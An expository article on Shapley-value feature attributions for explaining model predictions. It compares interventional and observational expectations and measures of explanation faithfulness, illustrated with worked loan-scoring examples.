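# Faithful post-hoc explanations and the choice between interventional and observational expectations

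## Models, feature coalitions and Shapley values

A post-hoc explanation explains why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output, without changing the model. A popular kind is feature attribution, which divides the output among the model's inputs. For example, it might attribute some points of a credit score to the applicant's income and others to the applicant's debts. Some of the demand for these explanations comes from the law. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the "right to explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the adverse action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

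Many attribution methods compare the model's output when a feature is known with its output when the feature is unknown. Two definitions of "unknown" are in common use. The interventional expectation averages the output over replacement values drawn without regard to the known features. The observational expectation averages it over values that are likely given the known features. When features are correlated, the two can yield different attributions for the same output, and Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, notes that researchers have given contradictory advice about which to use. The disagreement arises because machine learning borrowed Shapley values from game theory, which did not need to define a missing feature.

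A lender's scoring model will serve as an example. Mathematically, a trained model is a function f that takes a list of feature values and returns a number. Suppose this one uses only two features and gives these scores:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 500 | 540 |
| **High income** | 580 | 700 |

An applicant with a high income and low debt scores 700. Her two feature values are the explained input, x, which some papers call the explicand. An attribution is the number an explanation assigns to one of her features as its share of the output.

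If f were linear, that is, a weighted sum of the features, each feature's share would be its weight times its value. Chen and colleagues point out that even this calculation implicitly compares the applicant with someone whose value is zero. The scoring model above is not linear, because the effect of debt depends on income. Low debt adds 40 points if the applicant's income is low and 120 points if it is high.

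### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Hiding one feature at a time and measuring the change in the output can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. Hiding either 1 leaves the result certain to be 1, so the method gives neither value any credit, even though together they determine the result.

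Their remedy is to look at every combination of known and unknown features. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known and held at their values in the input being explained. The value function v(S) is the output credited to S when the remaining features are treated as missing. These terms come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they produce jointly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work on a given day. The problem is to decide how much to pay each employee, given the profit for every possible set of employees.

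In his 1953 paper *A value for n-person games*, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players to value the prospect of having to play a game. Players join a coalition one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the coalition's value when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of these credits over all possible orders of joining.

To do this for the loan applicant, v needs four numbers. Suppose for now that a missing feature takes its value from a reference applicant with a low income and high debt. With nothing known, the score is the reference applicant's, so v(∅) = 500. With only income known it is 580, with only debt known it is 540, and with both known it is the applicant's actual 700. There are two orders:

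- Income first: income raises the score from 500 to 580, a gain of 80. Debt then raises it from 580 to 700, a gain of 120.
- Debt first: debt raises the score from 500 to 540, a gain of 40. Income then raises it from 540 to 700, a gain of 160.

Income's Shapley value is the average of 80 and 160, which is 120. Debt's Shapley value is the average of 120 and 40, which is 80. The two values sum to the 200-point difference between the applicant and the reference.

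The general formula, for feature i in a set N of n features, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the gain from adding feature i to coalition S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all n! feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be arranged in |S|! orders, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With two features, both fractions are 1/2, which gives the simple averages above. With three, the fraction is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions that can precede it. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million.

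The same procedure fixes the "1 OR 1" case. If each hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result with both hidden is 3/4, and revealing either value raises it to 1. The value revealed first therefore contributes 1/4 and the second contributes 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over the two orders and assign 1/8 to each value.

### Four axioms about v

Averaging over orders might look like one reasonable scheme among many. Its special standing comes from a theorem: exactly one way of dividing the value satisfies four conditions, and it is the Shapley value. In the form that Štrumbelj and Kononenko use, the conditions are:

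- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the value of the full coalition. (This assumes v(∅) = 0. Otherwise they add up to the difference between v(N) and v(∅), like the 200 points above.)
- **Symmetry.** If adding i and adding j to any coalition that contains neither always gives the same value, i and j receive equal shares.
- **Dummy.** If adding i never changes the value of any coalition, i receives zero.
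- **Additivity.** If a game is the sum of two games, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Shapley needed only three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives his original efficiency axiom, which also covers the dummy condition. Under this axiom, if only the members of some group affect the value of any coalition, they divide the whole value among themselves.

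These conditions all apply to v, not to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, stress that there are "two functions at work": the model f, whose output needs explaining, and the set function v, which determines the shares. A property of one does not necessarily hold for the other.

In the loan example, a feature can be a dummy player in the game even though the model uses it. If the reference applicant instead has a low income and low debt, then v(∅) = v({debt}) = 540, because the applicant's debt is the same as the reference's, and v({income}) = v({income, debt}) = 700. Adding debt changes nothing in either order, so debt is a dummy player and receives zero, as the axiom requires, while income receives all 160 points. Yet f responds to debt by up to 120 points, so the zero does not mean that the model ignores debt. Rozenfeld invokes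 the same distinction between v and f for the opposite case, in which the dummy axiom holds for v even though a feature that the model does not use receives credit.

### Why someone has to choose v

In Shapley's setting, v is given as part of the problem. The company's profit on a day when two employees stay at home is a fact, at least in principle. A trained model, however, has no defined output for an input with a missing feature. The scoring model has an entry for "high income, low debt" and one for "high income, high debt", but none for "high income" alone. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes the model f, which takes only complete inputs, from the function an explanation needs, which also takes a subset of features and returns a number that depends only on the features in that subset. The paper calls this second function a subset extension of f if it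 agrees with f on complete inputs. Many functions qualify, because agreement on complete inputs does not determine the values on partial ones.

Existing methods extend f in different ways. Covert and colleagues compare 26 of them. Some set missing features to zero or to a default such as grey pixels, others blur part of an image, and others average the output over a distribution of replacement values. A few train new models that can work without the missing features. When the replacement value is zero, the attributions depend on how the data are encoded. Chen and colleagues show this using a linear model with gender as a feature and two equivalent encodings. For the same man, gender's attribution is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1.

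Shapley's theorem does not help with this choice, because it takes v as given. For the loan applicant, one reference gave income and debt 120 and 80 points, and the other gave them 160 and 0. Averaging over all four combinations of income and debt with equal weight gives a third answer. The coalition values become 580 with nothing known, 640 with income, 620 with debt and 700 with both, so income gets 70 points and debt gets 50. Each of the three answers satisfies all four axioms for its own v. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of possible games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" for model explanation. That is too strong, since the theorem still determines the attributions once v is chosen, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who cites uniqueness to defend a particular v.

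### How Shapley values reached machine learning

Researchers used Shapley values in regression analysis before using them to explain single predictions. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, the early work divided a linear regression's goodness of fit among its features by refitting the regression on different subsets of them. In 2009, Štrumbelj and co-workers applied the retraining approach to single predictions, defining v(S) as the output of a model trained only on the features in S. This avoids inventing values for missing features, but it requires the original training data and learning algorithm, and a new model for every coalition. It also changes what is being studied, since most of the outputs in the calculation no longer come from f.

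In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept f fixed. They defined v by averaging f's output over all possible values of the missing features, with every combination equally likely, and replaced the full calculation with sampling. The procedure draws a random order of the features and a random input, then builds two versions of that input. In both, features before feature i in the order take their values from the explained input, and features after it keep their random values. Feature i has the explained input's value in one version and the random value in the other. The difference between the model's two outputs, averaged over many draws, estimates the feature's Shapley value. For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, about 65,000 draws per feature are enough, even in the worst case, to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however large the feature space.

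Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, presented their "expectation Shapley values" as an extension of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method. A year later, they introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). They observed that six existing methods all explain an output as a base value plus one term per feature. They also proved that, once one chooses how to represent missing features, only the Shapley values fit this form and meet their three conditions, which are similar to the axioms above. Rozenfeld attributes SHAP's rapid spread to its basis in game theory, a fast algorithm that works on any model, and well-maintained open-source software.

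The 2017 paper defines v as the expected output of f given the values of the known features, which is the observational expectation. Lundberg and Lee considered exact SHAP values hard to compute, so they proposed an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Under that assumption, the known features carry no information about the missing ones, so replacements can be drawn without regard to the known values. This gives the interventional expectation. KernelSHAP, the paper's general-purpose algorithm, works this way, and Covert and colleagues report that it is the default behaviour of the SHAP software. The software therefore computes a different quantity from the one the paper defines, although the two are equal when the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observed that other researchers had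 begun to "improve" SHAP with closer approximations to the observational expectation. Whether those were improvements depends on which of the two expectations an explanation should use.

The gap appears even in a model with two features. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) describe a hypothetical removals company whose model recommends an applicant, with an output of 1, only if the applicant is both male and a good lifter. 90% of applicants are men, half of all applicants are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, they compute exact attributions, without sampling error, using the two versions of SHAP, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method (IME), and Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which dates from 2016.

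| Method | Source of the replacement values | Credit to "male" | Credit to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP as defined | Population, given the known features | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | Population, ignoring the known features | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| QII | Population, one feature at a time | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | All values equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

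## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

For the man who applied to the removals company, four methods gave four different explanations of the same output. Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. Researchers who prefer one method often argue that it is more faithful, meaning it represents the model's behaviour more accurately. Many of them use "fidelity" as a synonym.

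### Plausibility, accuracy and internal computation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce reasons that sound right but may not be the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe that it shows how the model reached its prediction.

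People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps people with a task is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg list the original SHAP paper among works that do not clearly separate faithfulness from plausibility. Lundberg and Lee had supported SHAP partly with evidence of plausibility, from user studies in which its values agreed better with human intuition than those of other methods.

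Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Suppose a lender's model gives a reliable borrower a low score because of her postcode. A faithful explanation attributes the low score to the postcode, even though that is a bad reason. A developer needs this information to correct the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness by comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct, because those answers reflect what the model should do.

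The relation between faithfulness and the model's internal computation is less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's "true reasoning process", which seems to refer to that computation. But many tests of faithfulness use only the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg find that some of these tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether this is true.

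Shapley-based attributions cannot show how a program computes its output if the value function v depends only on the outputs of f. For example, one program can compute "x₁ OR x₂" by checking x₁ first and stopping if it is 1, while another starts with x₂. When both inputs equal 1, each program reads only the input it checks first. The two programs still give the same output for every input, so they get the same attributions. Janzing and colleagues list this property as an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two models to have equal attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs. The faithfulness of such an attribution therefore depends on how well it represents the relation between f's inputs and outputs.

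### Three measures of faithfulness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will fall if the input changes. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of these predictions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr].$$

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the explained input x. The term in square brackets is the actual fall in the output, and $I^{\top}\phi$ is the predicted fall. Lower infidelity is better. If each feature equals 1 at its value in the explained input and 0 at its reference value, the predicted fall simplifies to the sum of the attributions of the features that the evaluator resets to the reference.

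The first calculation compared the loan applicant, who scored 700, with a reference applicant who scored 500. The loan applicant's Shapley values were 120 for income and 80 for debt. Resetting her income alone lowers her score to 540, a fall of 160, so the prediction of 120 is 40 points too low. Resetting her debt alone lowers it to 580, a fall of 120, so the prediction of 80 is also 40 points too low. Resetting both lowers it by 200, as predicted. If the evaluator makes these three changes equally often, the infidelity is (40² + 40² + 0²)/3, or about 1,067.

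Which attributions have the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator makes. If the evaluator resets only one feature at a time, attributions of 160 and 120 have zero infidelity, even though they add up to 280 points and the total difference is only 200. If the evaluator always resets both features together, any two attributions that add up to 200 have zero infidelity.

Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of these results and show that several well-known methods each minimise infidelity for some set of changes. For very small changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. They construct a function of two inputs, a and b, for which the gradient is misleading about larger changes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the gradient gives all the credit to a, but increasing b to 15.9 raises the output from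 16 to 18.

The other two measures apply to an explanation that selects a set of features, R, without giving them numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced them as part of a benchmark for models that classify text, where the features are words and R is known as a rationale. Let $x_R$ be the input with only the features in R, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them. Let f be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then

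$$\mathrm{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R),\qquad \mathrm{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}).$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, which means the selected words are enough to support the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means the model becomes much less confident without them. To apply these measures to attributions, an evaluator can let R contain the features with the highest values.

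The benchmark provides evidence that the more plausible of two explanations can be the less faithful one. In one test, a neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each review in several ways. One ranking used attention weights, which the network assigns to words as it processes a text. Another used LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. The attention weights agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 for LIME on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness, since removing its top-ranked words lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the attention weights.

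### Disagreement between the measures

Measures of faithfulness can conflict even when they involve no human judgement. Let f be "x₁ OR x₂", let both inputs equal 1, and let removing an input mean setting it to 0. Consider an explanation that selects only x₁. Keeping x₁ and removing x₂ leaves the output at 1, so the sufficiency score is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible. Removing x₁ and keeping x₂ also leaves the output at 1, so the comprehensiveness score is 1 − 1 = 0, which is poor because an explanation that selected both inputs would score 1. Both scores are correct, because x₁ is enough to produce the output but is not necessary for it.

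For "x₁ AND x₂", the results are reversed. Keeping only x₁ changes the output to 0, so the sufficiency score is 1, the worst possible. Removing x₁ also changes the output to 0, so the comprehensiveness score is 1, the best possible.

Infidelity leads to a different result for the OR function. If the evaluator removes one input at a time, the output never changes, so infidelity is lowest when both attributions are zero. The Shapley values with the same reference are 1/2 each. They imply that each removal lowers the output by 1/2, so their infidelity is 1/4. Testing attributions by removing single features therefore reintroduces the flaw that Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out to fix.

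Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that all three measures can reverse each other's rankings. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. They score three possible attributions, using the two highest-ranked features in each as the rationale:

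| Attributions of features 1–4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is best by one measure. The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity for single removals is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so they are a very poor rationale as measured by sufficiency.

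### What a faithfulness measure has to specify

To explain such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break each measure down into three choices. The evaluator chooses comparison inputs to run the model on, in addition to the explained input. An assessment rule then determines how well the model's output on each comparison input fits the explanation, and an aggregation rule combines these assessments into one number.

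For infidelity, the comparison inputs are the altered inputs x − I, the assessment is the squared error of the predicted change, and the aggregation is an average. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison input, the one without R, and the assessment is the fall in the output. Sufficiency uses the input with only R, and a smaller fall scores better. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures in this way. One of them, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of features and calculates the correlation between the falls in the output and the sums of the attributions. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling all the correct attributions would leave this score unchanged, but would make the infidelity score much worse.

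Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the measures differ. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, specify a shared concept differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Different measurement errors cannot explain the examples above, because every number in them is exact. Shanklin and colleagues also doubt that the concepts differ, because all eight measures check an explanation against the model's outputs. They conclude that researchers have specified a shared but incomplete concept in different ways.

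Their framework partly builds in this conclusion, because it admits only measures that depend on the model's outputs for the explained input and the comparison inputs. This excludes measures based on a rival concept of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to follow the model's internal computation. It also excludes measures that retrain the model.

Shanklin and colleagues' other argument is stronger and does not depend on the framework. An explanation can be accurate only if it amounts to a definite claim about the model, and attributions and rationales do not come with one. Someone who selects x₁ as the explanation of an output might mean that the output depends on x₁, or that x₁ is enough to produce it. An attribution of 120 points to income might be a prediction of what would happen if income changed, or just a way to rank income above debt. The right reading depends on the intended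 use. Shanklin and colleagues therefore describe faithfulness as incompletely specified until someone fixes a use, and they work through the example of the adverse action notices that US lenders must send.

Measuring faithfulness requires the same choice between interventional and observational expectations as computing the attributions. To remove a feature, an evaluator must replace its value, and the replacement determines which inputs the original is compared with. A test may therefore favour attributions that use the same kind of replacement, so its result alone cannot show which kind is right.

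### Shapley values as the best additive fit

For Shapley values, we can state precisely what the attributions approximate. Lundberg and Lee describe any explanation of a prediction as itself a model, simple enough to understand and close enough to the original to be useful. For attributions, the simple model's output for a coalition S is a base value φ₀ plus the attributions of the features in S.

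Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the sense in which Shapley values are the best numbers for this model. They minimise the weighted sum of squared errors

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}\mu(S)\Bigl(\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Bigr)^{2},\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

subject to two conditions: φ₀ must equal v(∅), and φ₀ plus all the attributions must equal v(N). In other words, the simple model has to be exactly right when no features are known and when all are known, and as close as possible for the coalitions in between. Janzing and colleagues trace this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and co-workers. KernelSHAP estimates the same fit from a sample of coalitions.

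The weights μ(S) are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With four features, a coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and a coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. Different weights would give different attributions. LIME also fits a simple model by weighted least squares, but Lundberg and Lee point out that its weights are heuristic, so its results are generally not Shapley values.

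The loan example can be solved by hand. The base value is 500, and the two attributions must add up to 200. Knowing only income gives a value of 580, which is 80 above the base, and knowing only debt gives 540, which is 40 above it. The attributions should be as close as possible to 80 and 40, but these add up to only 120. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the best fit splits the missing 80 points equally and adds 40 to each. This gives 120 for income and 80 for debt, the same Shapley values as before.

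The simple model gives 40 points too many for income alone (620 instead of 580) and for debt alone (580 instead of 540). These errors arise because a high income and low debt together add more points than the sum of their separate effects, which a sum of two fixed numbers cannot express. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that an explanation approximates the model and so must lose information. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

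Yeh and colleagues connect this fit to their infidelity measure. If the evaluator resets features to a baseline of zero and chooses which ones to reset using the weights μ(S), the Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity. They are the most faithful attributions in this sense, but that is a weak argument for preferring them to other methods, since the gradient is the most faithful attribution for a different set of changes.

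In the least-squares formula, f appears only through v. The fit keeps the attributions close to v but does not ensure that v represents f. With the 2009 retraining approach, for example, the Shapley values are the best additive fit to a v that comes mostly from models other than f. Computing v for more coalitions would make the estimates more precise, but v would still come mostly from those other models.

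Checking that the attributions add up correctly does not help either, because the efficiency axiom guarantees that they do for every competing definition of v that keeps f fixed. A Shapley-based attribution can therefore be faithful to f only if v is, except by coincidence. Sarpong and Commey say that v is often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of attribution.

### All inputs or realistic inputs

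It is unclear what would make v faithful to f, because f has no outputs for incomplete inputs to compare with v(S). We can at most ask whether v fairly summarizes f's outputs on complete inputs, and the answer depends on which of those inputs we consider.

Suppose that the lender's applicants all have either a high income and low debt or a low income and high debt. The scoring model still has outputs for the other two combinations, but no applicant ever receives them. Now imagine a second model that uses only income:

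| Input | Occurs among applicants | Original model | Income-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | Yes | 500 | 500 |
| High income, low debt | Yes | 700 | 700 |
| High income, high debt | No | 580 | 700 |
| Low income, low debt | No | 540 | 500 |

Whether an applicant who scores 700 should receive the same explanation from both models depends on which inputs are considered. Under one assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. On the full set of inputs, the two models' decisions differ because debt affects only the original model, and a faithful explanation should reflect this difference. On the inputs that occur, however, the models are identical, and a method that distinguished them would be relying on scores that nobody receives.

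Faithfulness to f on all inputs treats the model as a mathematical function. The score of 580 is as much a fact about the model as the score of 700, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Faithfulness to f's behaviour on realistic inputs, those on or near the data manifold (the region of input space where actual data lie), concerns what the model does for the population people use it on. When explaining the original model, the interventional expectation can use the score of 580 because it combines a high income with debts drawn from all applicants, while the observational expectation leaves that score out.

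*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) draws a similar distinction. It recommends the interventional expectation for attributions that should reflect a particular model, and the observational expectation for attributions that should reflect correlations in the data. For instance, a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may care little about the particular model that found them. But an explanation of how f behaves on realistic inputs is still an explanation of f, because the data determine which inputs count while the model produces the outputs. Dependence on the data is therefore not enough reason to reject the observational expectation. An argument against it has to show that an explanation of f should also cover what f does on inputs that never occur.

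## Two ways to average over missing features

Both expectations run the model on complete inputs and differ only in how they fill in the missing features. Let X be an input drawn at random from the data, and let "rest" stand for the features outside S. The interventional and observational value functions are

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\mathrm{rest}})\bigr],\qquad v_{\mathrm{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

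If the features take only a few possible values, we can write both as weighted sums over the possible replacements z:

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\sum_z f(x_S,z)\,P(X_{\mathrm{rest}}=z),\qquad v_{\mathrm{obs}}(S)=\sum_z f(x_S,z)\,P(X_{\mathrm{rest}}=z\mid X_S=x_S).$$

Both sums contain the same outputs of f but weight them differently. The interventional sum weights each z by its frequency in the whole population, while the observational sum weights it by its frequency among inputs that share the known values.

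Researchers also call the interventional expectation "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the observational one "conditional" or "on-manifold". "Interventional" comes from a causal reading, in which someone sets the model's inputs by hand. "Marginal" and "conditional" also have other uses. In game theory, a "marginal contribution" is the gain from adding a player to a coalition, whichever expectation defines v. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues call both quantities conditional expectations, one interventional and one observational.

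### A worked example with ten applicants

Suppose the lender has records of ten applicants. They serve as the background data, the sample that supplies replacement values.

| Income | Debt | Number of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 4 | 500 |
| Low | Low | 1 | 540 |
| High | High | 1 | 580 |
| High | Low | 4 | 700 |

The explained input is again the applicant with a high income and low debt, who scores 700. With nothing known, both expectations equal the average score of all ten applicants, which is 592. With both features known, both equal 700. They differ when only one feature is known. For the coalition that contains only income, the calculations are:

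- **Observational.** Keep only the five applicants with a high income and average their scores: (580 + 4 × 700)/5 = 676.
- **Interventional.** Keep all ten applicants, change everyone's income to high, and run the model again. Five of them have high debt and now score 580, and the other five have low debt and score 700. The average is 640.

The observational calculation removes rows from the data, while the interventional one overwrites a column. Repeating the steps for debt gives the remaining values:

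| Expectation | v(∅) | v({income}) | v({debt}) | v({income, debt}) | Income's attribution | Debt's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 592 | 640 | 620 | 700 | 64 | 44 |
| Observational | 592 | 676 | 668 | 700 | 58 | 50 |

Each pair of attributions adds up to 108 points, the difference between 700 and 592. The two expectations give the same total for any model and any data, because they are always equal for the empty coalition and the full one. Choosing between them changes only how the explanation divides that total.

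The observational values for single features are higher because income and debt are correlated. Half of all applicants have low debt, but four-fifths of those with a high income do. Learning that an applicant has a high income therefore raises her expected score both directly and because she probably has low debt. When income comes first in the order, it adds 84 points under the observational expectation, compared with 48 under the interventional one. When it comes second, it adds only 32, compared with 80, because her low debt has already made a high income likely. Income ends up with less credit in this example because the 48-point decrease when it comes second is larger than the 36-point increase when it comes first.

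### Dependence among the missing features

The interventional expectation drops the relation between the known features and the missing ones but preserves the relations among the missing features, because it takes all their values from the same row. Janzing and colleagues stress the second point, which is easy to miss in examples with two features.

Consider a model with three features that outputs their product, x₁x₂x₃. In half of the data all three features are 0, and in the other half all three are 1. The explained input is (1, 1, 1), and only x₁ is known. Three ways of filling in x₂ and x₃ give three different values:

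- The observational expectation uses only rows in which x₁ is 1. In those rows x₂ and x₃ are also 1, so the value is 1.
- The interventional expectation copies x₂ and x₃ together from a random row. They are both 0 or both 1, so the value is 1/2.
- A method that draws x₂ and x₃ separately gets two 1s only a quarter of the time, so the value is 1/4.

Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in 2016, draws each missing feature separately. Merrick and Taly call the resulting distribution "joint-marginal", which is confusing because the method discards the joint distribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same name and reports that the analysts in its study rated these explanations as the clearest.

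Separate draws can change even the value of the empty coalition. Half of the lender's ten applicants have a high income and half have low debt, so separate draws make all four combinations equally likely. This gives the empty coalition 580 points, the equal-weight average from the first loan calculations, instead of 592, so the attributions add up to 120 points instead of 108. Sundararajan and Najmi use a difference in totals like this one to prove that the two methods are not equivalent.

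The removals company's model shows the same effect. Half of its applicants are men who lift well, but drawing the two features separately produces such an applicant only 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). This is why the attributions from Quantitative Input Influence added up to 0.55, while KernelSHAP's added up to 0.50.

Defining v by the interventional expectation doesn't require assuming that the known and missing features are independent, because the average can be computed for correlated features too. Researchers often say that using this expectation means assuming independence. That description fits Lundberg and Lee, who use it to approximate the observational expectation.

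### Averaging over single reference inputs

A simpler method replaces missing features with their values in one reference input r, so that v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest). Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley. The first calculation for the loan applicant used this method and gave 120 points to income and 80 to debt.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley partly because the user can choose a reference that suits the question. For example, an applicant refused a loan may want to know only about features she can change. If she chooses a reference with the same age as hers, age receives no credit. When no single reference stands out, they offer Random Baseline Shapley, which draws the reference at random from a distribution. If that distribution is the data, this is the same as using the interventional expectation.

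To see why, let the background data contain m rows. The interventional value function is then

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r} f(x_S,r_{\mathrm{rest}}),$$

which is the average of m Baseline Shapley value functions, one for each row r. Shapley values are linear, so averaging value functions averages their attributions as well. Merrick and Taly prove this for any distribution of references. In the loan example, the average over all ten applicants gives the same 64 and 44 points as before:

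| Reference applicant | Number | Income's attribution | Debt's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 4 | 120 | 80 |
| Low income, low debt | 1 | 160 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| High income, low debt | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over all ten** | | **64** | **44** |

An interventional attribution thus summarizes many comparisons and can hide large differences among them. Merrick and Taly found an example in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3 because its positive and negative values nearly cancelled out. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in absolute value.

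The observational expectation does not generally decompose this way, because the rows it averages over depend on the coalition. In the loan example, it averages over ten applicants when neither feature is known, five when income is known, and four when both are known.

### A linear model with two correlated features

For a linear model, we can write the difference between the two expectations as a formula. Let f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r.

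Under the interventional expectation, a missing feature contributes its mean, which is 0. The four coalition values are therefore

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=b_1x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=b_1x_1+b_2x_2.$$

Each feature adds the same amount whether it comes first or second, so the attributions are b₁x₁ and b₂x₂. If the features are not standardised, feature i receives bᵢ times the difference between its value and its mean. For a linear model, using a single reference input with every feature at its mean gives the same attributions. This can fail for non-linear models, because the average of f's outputs need not equal f's output for the average input.

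The observational expectation also needs the expected value of the missing feature given the known one. If the features are jointly normal, as Chen and colleagues assume in their 2020 paper, the expected value of X₂ given X₁ = x₁ is rx₁. The two middle coalitions then become

$$v(\{1\})=b_1x_1+r\,b_2x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2+r\,b_1x_2.$$

Feature 1 adds v({1}) when it comes first and v({1, 2}) − v({2}) when it comes second. Averaging the two gives

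$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[b_1x_1+r\,b_2x_1\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[b_1x_1-r\,b_1x_2\bigr]=b_1x_1+\tfrac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2).$$

By the same steps,

$$\phi_2=b_2x_2-\tfrac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2).$$

Rozenfeld reports these formulas. Compared with the interventional attributions, they move credit from one feature to the other, and can do so even if b₁ is 0 and the model ignores x₁.

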